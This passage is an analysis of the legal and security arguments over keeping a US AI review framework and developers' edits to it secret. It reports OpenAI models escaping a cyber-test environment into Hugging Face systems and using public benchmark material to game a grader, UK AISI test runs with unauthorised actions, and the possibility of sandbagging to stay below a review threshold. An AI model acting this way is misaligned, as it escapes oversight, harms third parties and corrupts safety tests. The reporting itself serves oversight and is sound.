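The government largely chose the form this feedback took. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed binding rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan pointed out that this would apply to the compulsory requirements in OpenAI's plan, and that open consultation helps prevent companies from gaining too much influence over their regulator. If Congress adopted such a plan, much of what developers now tell officials privately could become part of the public record.

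The Act does not require public comment on a voluntary framework issued as a general statement of policy, which imposes no legal duties. It also exempts rules to the extent that they involve military or foreign affairs functions, which might cover some of the NSA's work.

The president's involvement is a less certain protection. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an agency under the Act, so Trump could issue the June order without public comment. But the order left the framework to the Treasury and two other departments, which are agencies. The strongest reason for skipping a comment period is therefore that the framework is voluntary. If officials made participation compulsory in practice, a developer could argue that the framework was really a binding rule. Courts have sometimes accepted such arguments about agency guidance.

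The White House could still have asked for public comments on the framework. OSTP did so for the 2025 Action Plan, which also imposed no binding rules on developers, and anyone could respond. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House instead showed the framework to a selected group of companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers.

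### Could the law on advisory committees apply?

The joint edits raise a separate legal question, which is whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to them. Congress passed the Act in 1972 partly to stop outside interests from advising officials out of public view. It covers groups that the president or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice, unless they consist entirely of government officials or employees. A covered committee needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, generally open them to the public and make its documents available, subject to exemptions.

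Courts have interpreted the law narrowly. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court decided that it did not cover an American Bar Association committee that advised the department on possible judges. The association had created the committee, and the government did not control it. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a case about President Clinton's health care task force, a federal appeals court distinguished between a group that gives collective advice and several people who each give their own. The same court ruled in 2005 that Vice President Cheney's energy task force fell outside the law because outsiders had no vote or veto over its decisions.

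The known facts about the three AI companies are mixed on whether the law applies. A joint submission looks like collective advice, but 杨, relaying The Information, wrote that the companies had jointly submitted their *respective* edits, which could mean three sets of comments in one package. It is also unclear who decided to combine them. If ONCD had asked the companies to form a group and agree on recommendations, the case for applying the law would be much stronger, especially if the group had met repeatedly. If the companies chose to coordinate their replies to a draft, the law probably would not apply.

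Even a successful claim might not make the edits public, because the government can close meetings and withhold documents to protect classified information or trade secrets. The government would still normally have to disclose that the committee existed and name its members. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House would not say who had seen the framework.

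## The difference between classified, confidential and unpublished material

Officials can keep information from the public by classifying it, by promising a company to keep it confidential, or simply by not publishing it. The risks of disclosure are different for each. Someone who leaks classified information may go to prison, and a company that breaks a confidentiality agreement may face a lawsuit. A company that describes an ordinary unpublished document usually risks only annoying the officials who wrote it.

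### Classified material

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the formal US rules for classification. An authorised official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The government must also own, produce or control the information. The lowest of the three classification levels is called "Confidential", which is unrelated to commercial confidentiality.

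In the White House order of June, classification applies to the benchmarks and the threshold. The clause on the framework does not mention it.

A developer's comments could contain classified material if officials had shared some with the company. Suppose a company learned in a classified briefing that a test's threshold was a score of 70, and wrote back that 70 was too low. It could not publish that comment, but it could probably publish a general complaint about secret thresholds.

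### Confidential company information

Developers give the government information that competitors would want, such as launch dates, security plans and details of unreleased models. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. The June order's nondisclosure requirements probably have a similar purpose. These rules protect the developer, which can normally reveal its own secrets.

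Confidentiality agreements can also bind the company. For example, a developer might promise not to reveal how officials test for a dangerous ability, because someone could use the details to train a model to pass the tests.

### Unclassified documents that officials do not publish

The White House had just declined to describe the framework when one of its officials told Axios on 3 August, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them ..." Axios noted the next day that the June order does not require anyone to publish the framework.

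The official was right that agencies can keep many unclassified documents private until someone asks for them. But FOIA also requires agencies to disclose some records without a request, including statements of general policy they have adopted (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The best legal reason for having skipped a public comment period is that the framework is a general policy statement. If it is, the agencies may have had a duty to publish it unless an exemption applied. Officials could reply that it is an arrangement with particular companies, not a general policy.

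Some unclassified documents carry the label "controlled unclassified information", which means that a law or government-wide policy requires officials to protect them. The label does not by itself exempt a document from FOIA. It is not publicly known whether the framework carries this label.

### Can a developer publish its own comments?

No publicly known terms forbid OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from publishing their comments on the draft framework. The comments are therefore best described as unpublished, though some passages may be confidential or classified.

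A ban could still exist. ONCD might have asked the companies to promise secrecy when it circulated the draft, and the framework or the agreements with CAISI might include such a promise. All of these documents are unpublished, so the lack of a known ban is only weak evidence that there is none. Microsoft's blog post about its CAISI agreement suggests that the agreement allows some public discussion. The rule against copying the framework on 4 August concerned the government's finished text, not the companies' own writing.

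Even without a ban, a company would have to check its comments before publishing them, as OpenAI did with its public letters to OSTP, including one that Lehane (2025) sent in October. A company that expected only officials to read its edits might have written more freely, and its lawyers would need to remove sensitive passages. They could probably do that within days, so the need for review does not explain months of silence.

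### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

The most detailed official information about the framework's secrecy comes from a FOIA case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. The plaintiff is a non-profit that works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States.

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers six categories of records. Three concern the framework: its complete text, the companies that took part or were invited or considered, and its legal basis. The other three concern the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a software vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House announced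 in July under another part of the June order.

Protect Democracy asked the agencies to process the requests faster than usual. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", and Protect Democracy appealed the next day. OSTP asked the group to deliver the request by another route, which it did on 25 August. The other two agencies did not answer within the ten days the law allows for a decision on faster processing.

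Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) stated that the organization "does not seek classified information" and excluded the benchmarks and thresholds from its requests. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, because of what the official had told Axios and because private companies had already seen it. The memorandum asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September, so that the public could use them while Congress and state legislators made decisions about AI.

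These filings are advocacy, and they sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. Both call the government's 30 days with a model "exclusive" access, a word the June order does not use.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also filed a request for the framework, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Hammond called final agency decisions like this one "textbook public records".

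By mid-September OSTP had released 132 pages to Protect Democracy, with almost everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages show little except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report to the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI, lists them as:

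- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

### What the government withheld on 30 October

ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records (60 pages) and refused to release any part of them. It refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information. Protect Democracy posted ONCD's letter online with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it withholds and gives its legal grounds. Bot Mutiny's summary of the index shows three groups of records.

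| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, including one Commerce Department letter | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government released no text, but the index confirms several details that the public had known only from the press or unnamed officials. The framework exists as a seven-page document, and its date is consistent with the White House's statement that it was complete by 1 August. The draft order is dated three days after Trump called off the signing ceremony, which supports reports that officials soon returned to the plan.

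The most informative messages, those about trusted partners, show that officials were already clearing organisations for early access in June, five weeks before the framework was finished, and were still doing so in mid-September. ONCD said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. So developers apparently proposed their own customers as trusted partners, and officials decided which of them could have the model. The index does not show how officials chose.

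The government offered the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. According to the index, the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The index lists no separate legal opinion and nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Such documents may not exist, or the search may have missed them. *Freedom of Information Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, explains that an agency in a FOIA lawsuit must show that it made a good-faith effort to search with methods likely to find the records.

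In the documents it had reviewed by 6 November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. The 30 October letter therefore gives only the government's position, which a judge may reject.

### Exemptions 1 and 3

The Congressional Research Service says FOIA's nine exemptions "permit" agencies to withhold records but "do not require" them to. Other laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act, may still forbid disclosure. Since 2016, agencies that rely on an exemption have also had to show that they can foresee harm from disclosure, unless another law prohibits it. They must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

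Exemption 1 protects national security information that is "in fact properly classified", according to the statutory text in the *Overview of Exemptions* from the Treasury's alcohol and tobacco bureau. ONCD wrote in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which resembles the Top Secret standard of "exceptionally grave damage".

That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or only some passages may be classified. Officials may also have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a document after someone requests it under FOIA, but only case by case and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official.

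If the whole framework was already classified on 4 August, the company employees who read it at the White House should have had security clearances and signed nondisclosure agreements, which would give them a strong legal reason to keep quiet about it. But Axios and Nolan did not mention clearances in their reports on the meeting, and several people described the contents to journalists within days, so the participants probably did not think they were handling Top Secret material.

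Protect Democracy would still struggle to win on this point. Courts usually defer to officials on national security, and an anonymous remark to a reporter does not count as an official disclosure. But a judge can read the document privately to check whether the claim is plausible.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. An agency must identify the statute and show that the records belong to the category it protects, according to FOIA guidance from the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre. The government has relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as the technical signs of an attack or a method of blocking one. Neither a list of customers nor a procedure for reviewing models obviously fits either description. The government might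 argue that giving a powerful model to defenders is itself a defensive measure, but this would stretch the term considerably.

### Exemption 4 and the *Argus Leader* test

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the government has obtained from a person or company and that is privileged or confidential. The Supreme Court explained what "confidential" means in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had ordered the department to release the figures because the shops could not show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm.

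The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The justices did not decide whether information given without that assurance could also be confidential.

The decision makes it easier for AI developers to keep business details secret, because they would no longer have to prove serious damage to their market position. But the 2016 requirement to show foreseeable harm did not apply in that case. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that under this requirement an agency must show that disclosure would harm the company's commercial or financial interests. *Seife* does not bind the court in Washington hearing Protect Democracy's case.

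The information must also be commercial. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), a case about companies that supplied a drug for executions, the appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial just because its release could hurt a company's business. A developer's training costs would clearly be commercial, but its opinion that the Treasury should not lead a cybersecurity review probably would not.

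### Exemption 5 and the *Klamath* test

Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act protects memos and letters within or between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government has invoked the privileges for presidential communications, legal advice and deliberations. These privileges let officials discuss a decision frankly before they make it.

Withholding the draft order looks like a normal use of this exemption, since the document was a draft and contained legal discussion. Withholding the finished framework is harder to justify, because the privilege for deliberations does not generally cover a policy that an agency has adopted, and officials had shown the framework to outside companies.

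Hammond argued that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework "do not have executive privilege". The privilege belongs to the president, but agencies can invoke it in FOIA cases for communications with the president or close White House advisers. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development that officials had circulated widely in the government. The framework went outside the government, to private companies, so the privilege would be difficult to defend if the document turned out to be unclassified.

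The 2001 Supreme Court case *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* bears directly on the companies' edits. The department was planning how to divide scarce water in the Klamath River basin in Oregon and California, and had asked the Klamath and other tribes for their views. An association of irrigators who wanted the same water requested the tribes' submissions. The department argued that these were internal documents, much like advice from a paid consultant.

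The justices unanimously disagreed. Consultants can sometimes count as part of an agency because they have no interests of their own to defend when they advise it, but the tribes were asking for water that others would lose. The tribes' submissions therefore fell outside Exemption 5, even though the department had requested them.

The AI companies look more like the tribes than like consultants. They were commenting on rules for their own products, and they reportedly asked to remain free to run A/B tests. Some of what they wanted could also disadvantage competitors that did not take part. The government's best counterargument would be to cite *National Institute of Military Justice v. Department of Defense* (2008), in which the appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon withhold comments it had requested from outside lawyers on rules for military trials. But unlike the developers, those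 lawyers were not seeking a benefit for themselves.

If the companies marked up ONCD's draft, their changes would appear alongside government text that the deliberative privilege might protect. An agency could black out the draft and release only the companies' additions, but readers might struggle to understand them.

### Nobody asked for the companies' comments

Neither the six categories in Protect Democracy's original request nor the four in its narrowed version mention comments or edits from developers. One of the original categories, records identifying participating companies, might have covered an email containing the edits, but the narrowed request dropped it.

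The refusal of 30 October therefore did not cover the companies' edits, and no agency is publicly known to have claimed an exemption for them. The refusal is not evidence that the companies did or did not ask for secrecy. The government had no reason to list the edits in the index, so their absence from it does not cast doubt on reports that they exist. Even if Protect Democracy won everything it now seeks, the public would see the finished framework but not which parts the companies had changed.

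Someone could file a new Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request for the edits. The obvious place to send it is the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which reportedly circulated the draft. ONCD accepts that FOIA applies to it, and its *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (March 2026) proposes its own rules for handling requests. The law does not cover the president's immediate staff, so a request might miss any copies that the companies sent only to them.

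A new FOIA request could also reveal what the developers want. Under a 1987 executive order, an agency considering the release of a company's confidential commercial information must generally notify the company and let it object. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would then have to decide which passages to try to keep private, and why. If ONCD released the edits over a company's objection, the company could sue to stop it, and would have to give a court its reasons. FOIA would not prevent a developer from publishing its own copy, because the law governs only what agencies do.

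### How the rules apply to one letter

Suppose a developer sends ONCD a letter about a model it plans to launch in three months. The letter includes the model's score on the government's cyber benchmark and the planned release date. The developer also objects that the 30-day review is too long and lists 20 customers it would like as trusted partners.

The benchmark score is probably classified, because the June order classifies the process that produced it. Officials could withhold it under Exemption 1, and the developer could not publish it without permission. The developer could normally publish the result of its own cyber test on the same model.

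A planned release date is commercial information that companies usually keep private. If officials had promised confidentiality, the date would pass the *Argus Leader* test, so they could withhold it under Exemption 4. The developer could still announce the date whenever it liked. After the launch, officials would struggle to show that disclosing the date could still cause harm.

The objection to the 30-day period has the weakest protection. It is an opinion about government policy, and the *Klamath* decision makes it difficult to treat a self-interested company's opinion as an internal government document. If the developer explained that a delay would cost it $50 million a week, officials could black out that figure under Exemption 4 and release the rest. They could also withhold their own notes on how to respond. The developer could publish the objection the same day unless it had signed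 a secrecy agreement.

The list of trusted partners is the hardest to sort, because its status may change when officials act on it. The developer's original list of 20 customers would probably qualify as confidential commercial information. If officials then approved 12 of them, that choice would be the government's own decision, and Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from someone outside the government. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the appeals court in New York ordered the release of records about emergency loans to banks partly because the Federal Reserve had itself decided to make the loans. The government could still argue that naming the 12 would reveal part of the customer list, or that hackers would target organisations known to have the model. If a judge accepted that the names were properly classified, Exemption 1 alone would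 keep them secret, and the developer could not publish them either.

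## Security as a reason for withholding feedback

Even where no law or agreement stops a developer from publishing its comments, the company might decide that publishing them would be dangerous. The argument runs like this:

1. Feedback on a test reveals what the test measures or where a model is weak.
2. Criminals or hostile states could use that information.
3. Developers should therefore keep their feedback private.

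The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that a developer could not remove the dangerous passages and publish the rest.

### Who makes the argument

Government officials have relied on the security argument most. In June 2026, officials including Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

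Cairncross also came closest to publicly attributing the argument to companies. On 4 August, the day of the White House meeting on the framework, he told the Black Hat security conference that there were "specific security concerns" and that "industry has been very sensitive to this as well". The full sentence, quoted in CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), begins with the aim of getting AI to cyber defenders quickly, so he may have meant that companies worry about powerful models reaching the wrong people. He did not name any developer or mention developers' comments on the framework.

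Some commentators partly accept the security argument. Campus Technology wrote that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could give malicious actors "a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems". A Semafor columnist argued that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. But the columnist thought keeping the whole process secret did not inspire confidence.

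OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have applied the security argument to their own comments. Google came closest in 2025, when it warned that compulsory disclosures could help people get around safeguards, but it was referring to technical details of models. The White House was slow to give a security reason. It did not respond when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private, and the security claim in its letter of 30 October did not cover the companies' edits.

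### What different comments would reveal

The security argument is strongest for comments on a test's content. Suppose a developer told officials that half the tasks in the classified cyber benchmark involved one type of industrial control software, and that the benchmark should cover other types too. Anyone who read this would learn what half the test measured and what it might be missing. A hostile state could use that information to judge its own hacking models. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could train its model to do badly on those tasks and so stay below the threshold for a covered frontier model.

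An incident at OpenAI shows how models can use information about a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of them had read the public paper and code for the benchmark, ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most had found a way to get the right answers without solving the tasks, but they inferred from the public material that the grader would also check their method. They kept trying to get past this check, although OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it.

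The public documentation helped the models cheat, and the private changes to the grader misled them. Both are reasons to keep a government benchmark's tasks and scoring secret. But developers could still train for the test if officials shared those details with them.

Publishing comments about a model's weaknesses can also be dangerous. If a developer disclosed that its safeguards failed on a certain kind of request, attackers could try that kind of request the same day. The danger would fall once the developer fixed the fault, so this is a better reason for delaying publication than for withholding the comments permanently.

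The government itself has published weaknesses in AI models. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd pointed out that CAISI had reported significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The comparison with American models is imperfect, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so attackers could already study them closely, and because Washington had a competitive reason to publicise their faults.

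The known requests about the review itself would reveal much less. Some companies reportedly wanted officials to have a model for 14 days instead of 90. A hostile state would learn little from this, since it could already guess that AI companies dislike delays. It would learn from the request to keep running A/B tests that developers try different versions of their products on users, as software companies have done for years. Neither request would help anyone break into a computer or defeat a safeguard.

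Even a comment about procedure can be sensitive, so a comment's subject is only a rough guide to the danger of publishing it. The government may hold copies of unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which thieves would value. If a developer complained that a particular government facility had poor access controls, publishing the complaint would show thieves which facility to target.

### Publishing the rules but not the test

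Critics of the secrecy usually accept that the benchmark should stay classified, but they want the government to publish the rules of the review process. Protect Democracy made this distinction in its lawsuit, which asked for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" of the review.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it would assess models and what appeals developers would have. According to Campus Technology, they requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. A developer could divide its comments in the same way, publishing those that aren't sensitive and keeping the rest private.

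Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy non-profit, argued for publishing the rules by comparing AI companies with banks. Its president, Brad Carson, said in an ARI statement that a bank's outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. In a 9 September letter to Trump, which ARI (2026) published online, a coalition urged the White House to release the framework.

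The companies commented on the framework and not, as far as anyone has reported, on the benchmark. The June order assigns mostly procedural matters to the framework, so most of the companies' edits were probably about procedure, although some could have mentioned the classified threshold or the protection of models in government hands.

### When harmless details become useful together

Defenders of secrecy can reply that an adversary may combine details that are harmless on their own. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic theory, and American courts have taken it seriously. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions and researchers involved in a Cold War programme, accepting that a seemingly trivial fact could help a foreign intelligence service identify a source.

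The same could happen with comments on AI testing. Suppose one company wrote in its comments that it planned to release a model to trusted partners on 1 March, and another named the building where officials keep models under review. Under the public June order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before that release, so a spy could work out that the building might hold the new model from 30 January. If three companies objected to the same kind of test, a reader might also guess that their models shared something the companies wanted to hide.

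This reply justifies careful editing more than complete silence. In the example, removing the date and the building's name would solve the problem. The theory can also justify withholding too much, because almost any fact could be a piece of some mosaic. To use it fairly, a company or agency should be able to say what kind of harm it expects from combining facts, even if it cannot describe every piece.

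Many of the details are already public. By 6 August, Nolan and Axios had reported how officials planned to receive and guard the models. If a company repeated those details in its published comments, an adversary would learn little new, but the confirmation would be of some use because anonymous sources can be wrong.

### What OpenAI published about the Hugging Face incident

Developers have also published security findings that look much more sensitive than a comment on a review period. On 26 August OpenAI released a report on the Hugging Face incident that identified the models involved, gave a detailed timeline and described weaknesses in the company's own research systems. The report ran to 37 pages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

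Some of the disclosures were embarrassing for OpenAI. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the worst of the attack. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the employees on call said there was no need to stop it. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to early signals. It also set out plans to improve containment and monitoring, and said it was publishing the report to share lessons that might help the rest of the industry.

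OpenAI managed the risk partly by telling the maker of one affected program about a vulnerability on 6 July, seven weeks before publication, and partly by leaving details out of the report. Forlini noted that the report contained no code and did not give the prompt that started the models on their task. Hugging Face's own account, published on 29 July, was more open about the technical evidence and included lines of code.

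On the same day as OpenAI's report, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, released a 91-page analysis of how the models had behaved. At OpenAI's invitation, three researchers spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 AI agents (models working through tasks on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

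OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the analysis. The researchers said they had noted any omission important to their conclusions. Where METR explained a redaction, it cited intellectual property, not security. For example, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' private reasoning, while the researchers' confidential report had more than 100. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

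OpenAI was under pressure to publish. Hugging Face had revealed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and AI executives soon demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised on 24 July to publish what it learned "for everyone". The case is therefore weak evidence of what the company would disclose without such pressure. But it shows that OpenAI could prepare a detailed public account of a serious security failure within about five weeks of discovering its role.

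### What UK AISI published about its own tests

The British institute's account of its July tests is a closer comparison, because a government body tested commercial models and then published what went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that the 19 unauthorised actions came from 10 of 122 test runs, and named the models responsible. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions, but in several cases only an alert person stopped the model from succeeding.

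The institute openly acknowledged faults in the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable unless the model went beyond its limits. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Before publishing, AISI warned GitHub, worked with it to remove what the models had left behind, and contacted others who were affected. It said it was disclosing the incident so others could learn from it. It also paused its most dangerous cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the security changes that had allowed the institute to resume most of its work.

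A tester that depends on voluntary access could lose that access by being open. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. The reason is more likely an American request to test models first than the incident report.

Protect Democracy cited the OpenAI and METR reports in its lawsuit as evidence that AI safety research needs prompt disclosure. It argued that outside researchers cannot tell whether the government's review tests for the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the reports describe past incidents, and OpenAI and METR had time to fix some of the problems before publishing. A benchmark stays in use, so if its tasks became public, officials would have to replace them, which could take much longer than repairing a software fault. Although the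 reports are strong evidence that organisations can discuss security failures safely, they are weak evidence that publishing test questions would be safe.

### How much of the silence security can justify

Security can justify withholding benchmark tasks, scores and thresholds, weaknesses developers have not yet fixed, and details of how the government stores models. It may also justify removing dates or names that would be dangerous if combined. But it cannot justify withholding a general opinion about the length of a review, the freedom to run A/B tests or the meaning of "state-of-the-art". Much of the July editing probably concerned those subjects, judging by what is known of it.

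Security can be part of a company's real motive for withholding feedback even when it is a weak justification. If nobody has demanded the comments, a cautious company may withhold all of them rather than risk releasing something sensitive by mistake, even if its security staff would object to only a few lines.

Without taking any such risk, a company could also say that it had commented on the framework, list the subjects it had raised and state that it was withholding the details for security reasons. None of the three developers is known to have done so.

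## Competition as a reason for withholding feedback

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have commercial reasons for keeping their July edits private. They might want to protect trade secrets, avoid looking as if they resist safety checks, or keep rivals from seeing how they influence the rules. For example, hackers would gain nothing from reading that a company wanted officials to keep its model for 14 days instead of 90, but a competitor might learn something from the request, and customers might think less of the company. As far as anyone has reported, none of the three has given any of these reasons. The evidence comes from their behavior elsewhere, Anthropic's warnings to investors, and inferences by lawyers and commentators.

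### Trade secrets

Protect Democracy noted in its lawsuit that AI developers had been releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months. At that pace, a month's warning of a launch is valuable. A competitor that read a complaint about the timing of a review could work out roughly when a new model was due, and could launch its own model or cut its prices first. A developer's questions could also reveal information. If it asked whether a model with a certain hacking skill would count as covered, competitors could infer that it probably had such a model.

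The law firm Ropes & Gray told clients that the 30-day window raised "significant intellectual property and competitive concerns" and advised them to study the terms before joining. The firm was writing about access to the model itself, which is worth far more to a competitor than a set of comments.

Competitors can also use a weakness they learn about. In June, Amazon reportedly told the White House about a flaw in Anthropic's Fable model, and the export controls followed. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also sells rival models. Fortune (2026) offered the charitable explanation that Amazon was genuinely alarmed, and noted reports that Amazon had gone to Anthropic first. More cynical analysts pointed to the rivalry, and one said that Amazon would often "view Anthropic as the enemy".

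Competition is a real concern for developers, and Google and OpenAI have both argued in public for keeping trade secrets out of the disclosures that governments require. But it does not explain the silence about the July edits very well. If the edits were joint, as reported, each company let two of its closest competitors read them, so it probably did not include a launch date or an unannounced capability. The edits could still be secret from Meta, xAI, Microsoft and foreign developers. Any comments that a company sent on its own are more likely to contain trade secrets, but the company could publish even those once the model was on sale, or sooner with the secrets blacked out.

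### The risk of looking reluctant

Developers advertise their cooperation with government testers. Anthropic names UK AISI and CAISI on its website among the organisations that have tested its models. OpenAI announced in the week of the June order that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Ropes & Gray warned that companies that stayed out could face "informal pressure or reputational risk" as their peers joined.

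If a company gets credit for taking part in testing, it could lose some of that credit by asking for less testing. Even if it had sensible reasons for wanting a 14-day review, the headline would probably be that it wanted to cut safety testing by 84%.

Anthropic may have the most to lose, because it presents itself as the developer that takes safety most seriously. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) argued in June that Anthropic's support for regulation was good marketing because it was sincere. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, was less charitable but agreed that the company gets good publicity from being open about safety risks.

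Anthropic's investors may want something different from the people who trust it on safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value its shares less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company claimed a great mission in its prospectus while trying to sound like a normal company. By publishing no comment, Anthropic avoids the risk that asking for longer reviews could worry shareholders or that asking for shorter ones could disappoint people who trust it on safety.

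However, these companies often accept bad publicity. Google publicly criticised the European code of practice even as it signed it. Anthropic openly opposed the original version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic has also told investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Embarrassment evidently does not stop these companies from arguing publicly, in general terms, that regulation is commercially costly.

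Specific wording may be more sensitive than general principles. According to a Politico report that Lansing relayed, Anthropic's representatives were quietly promoting their own AI safety bill in Congress in October, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing "more than 50 people". Anthropic had already published the principle that officials should be able to stop dangerous releases, but it circulated the bill privately. The reported request about A/B tests fits the same pattern, since OpenAI had already raised the general concern in public.

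A number such as 50 deaths is easy to mock, and exact wording shows what a company would accept. Concern for reputation is therefore a more plausible reason for withholding line-by-line edits than for withholding a company's general view of testing. But nobody outside the talks knows whether the July edits contained anything embarrassing.

### Influence over rules that rivals cannot see

Companies that help write a rule have an advantage over competitors that cannot read it, because they know what officials want and can prepare for it. Those competitors also cannot object to clauses they have not seen. Stan made this argument in September, and the coalition that wrote to Trump that month also said that secrecy helps the largest developers.

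Publishing the edits would let other companies respond to them. For example, the three developers might ask for an exemption that only a company with millions of users could use. A start-up that read the request could ask officials to reject it or to add an exemption for smaller services. If the talks were private, the start-up would not see the request, so officials would not hear its objection.

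Influence over how officials choose trusted partners could be especially valuable to a developer, because the developer could then steer early access towards its best customers. Ropes & Gray warned that the framework might create tiers, with some companies getting "preferential early access to the most capable models". The records that the government withheld in October suggest that developers proposed their own customers, but do not show that any developer influenced the criteria.

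All of this is evidence that the companies benefit from secrecy, but not that they wanted it. The White House decided whom to invite and stopped them from copying the document. No public account of the talks describes a developer asking officials to hide the framework from its competitors. In June, OpenAI also published a detailed plan for testing, which any rival could criticize. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to shape the rules out of public view, it would probably have sent that plan privately too.

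### When silence looks like bad news

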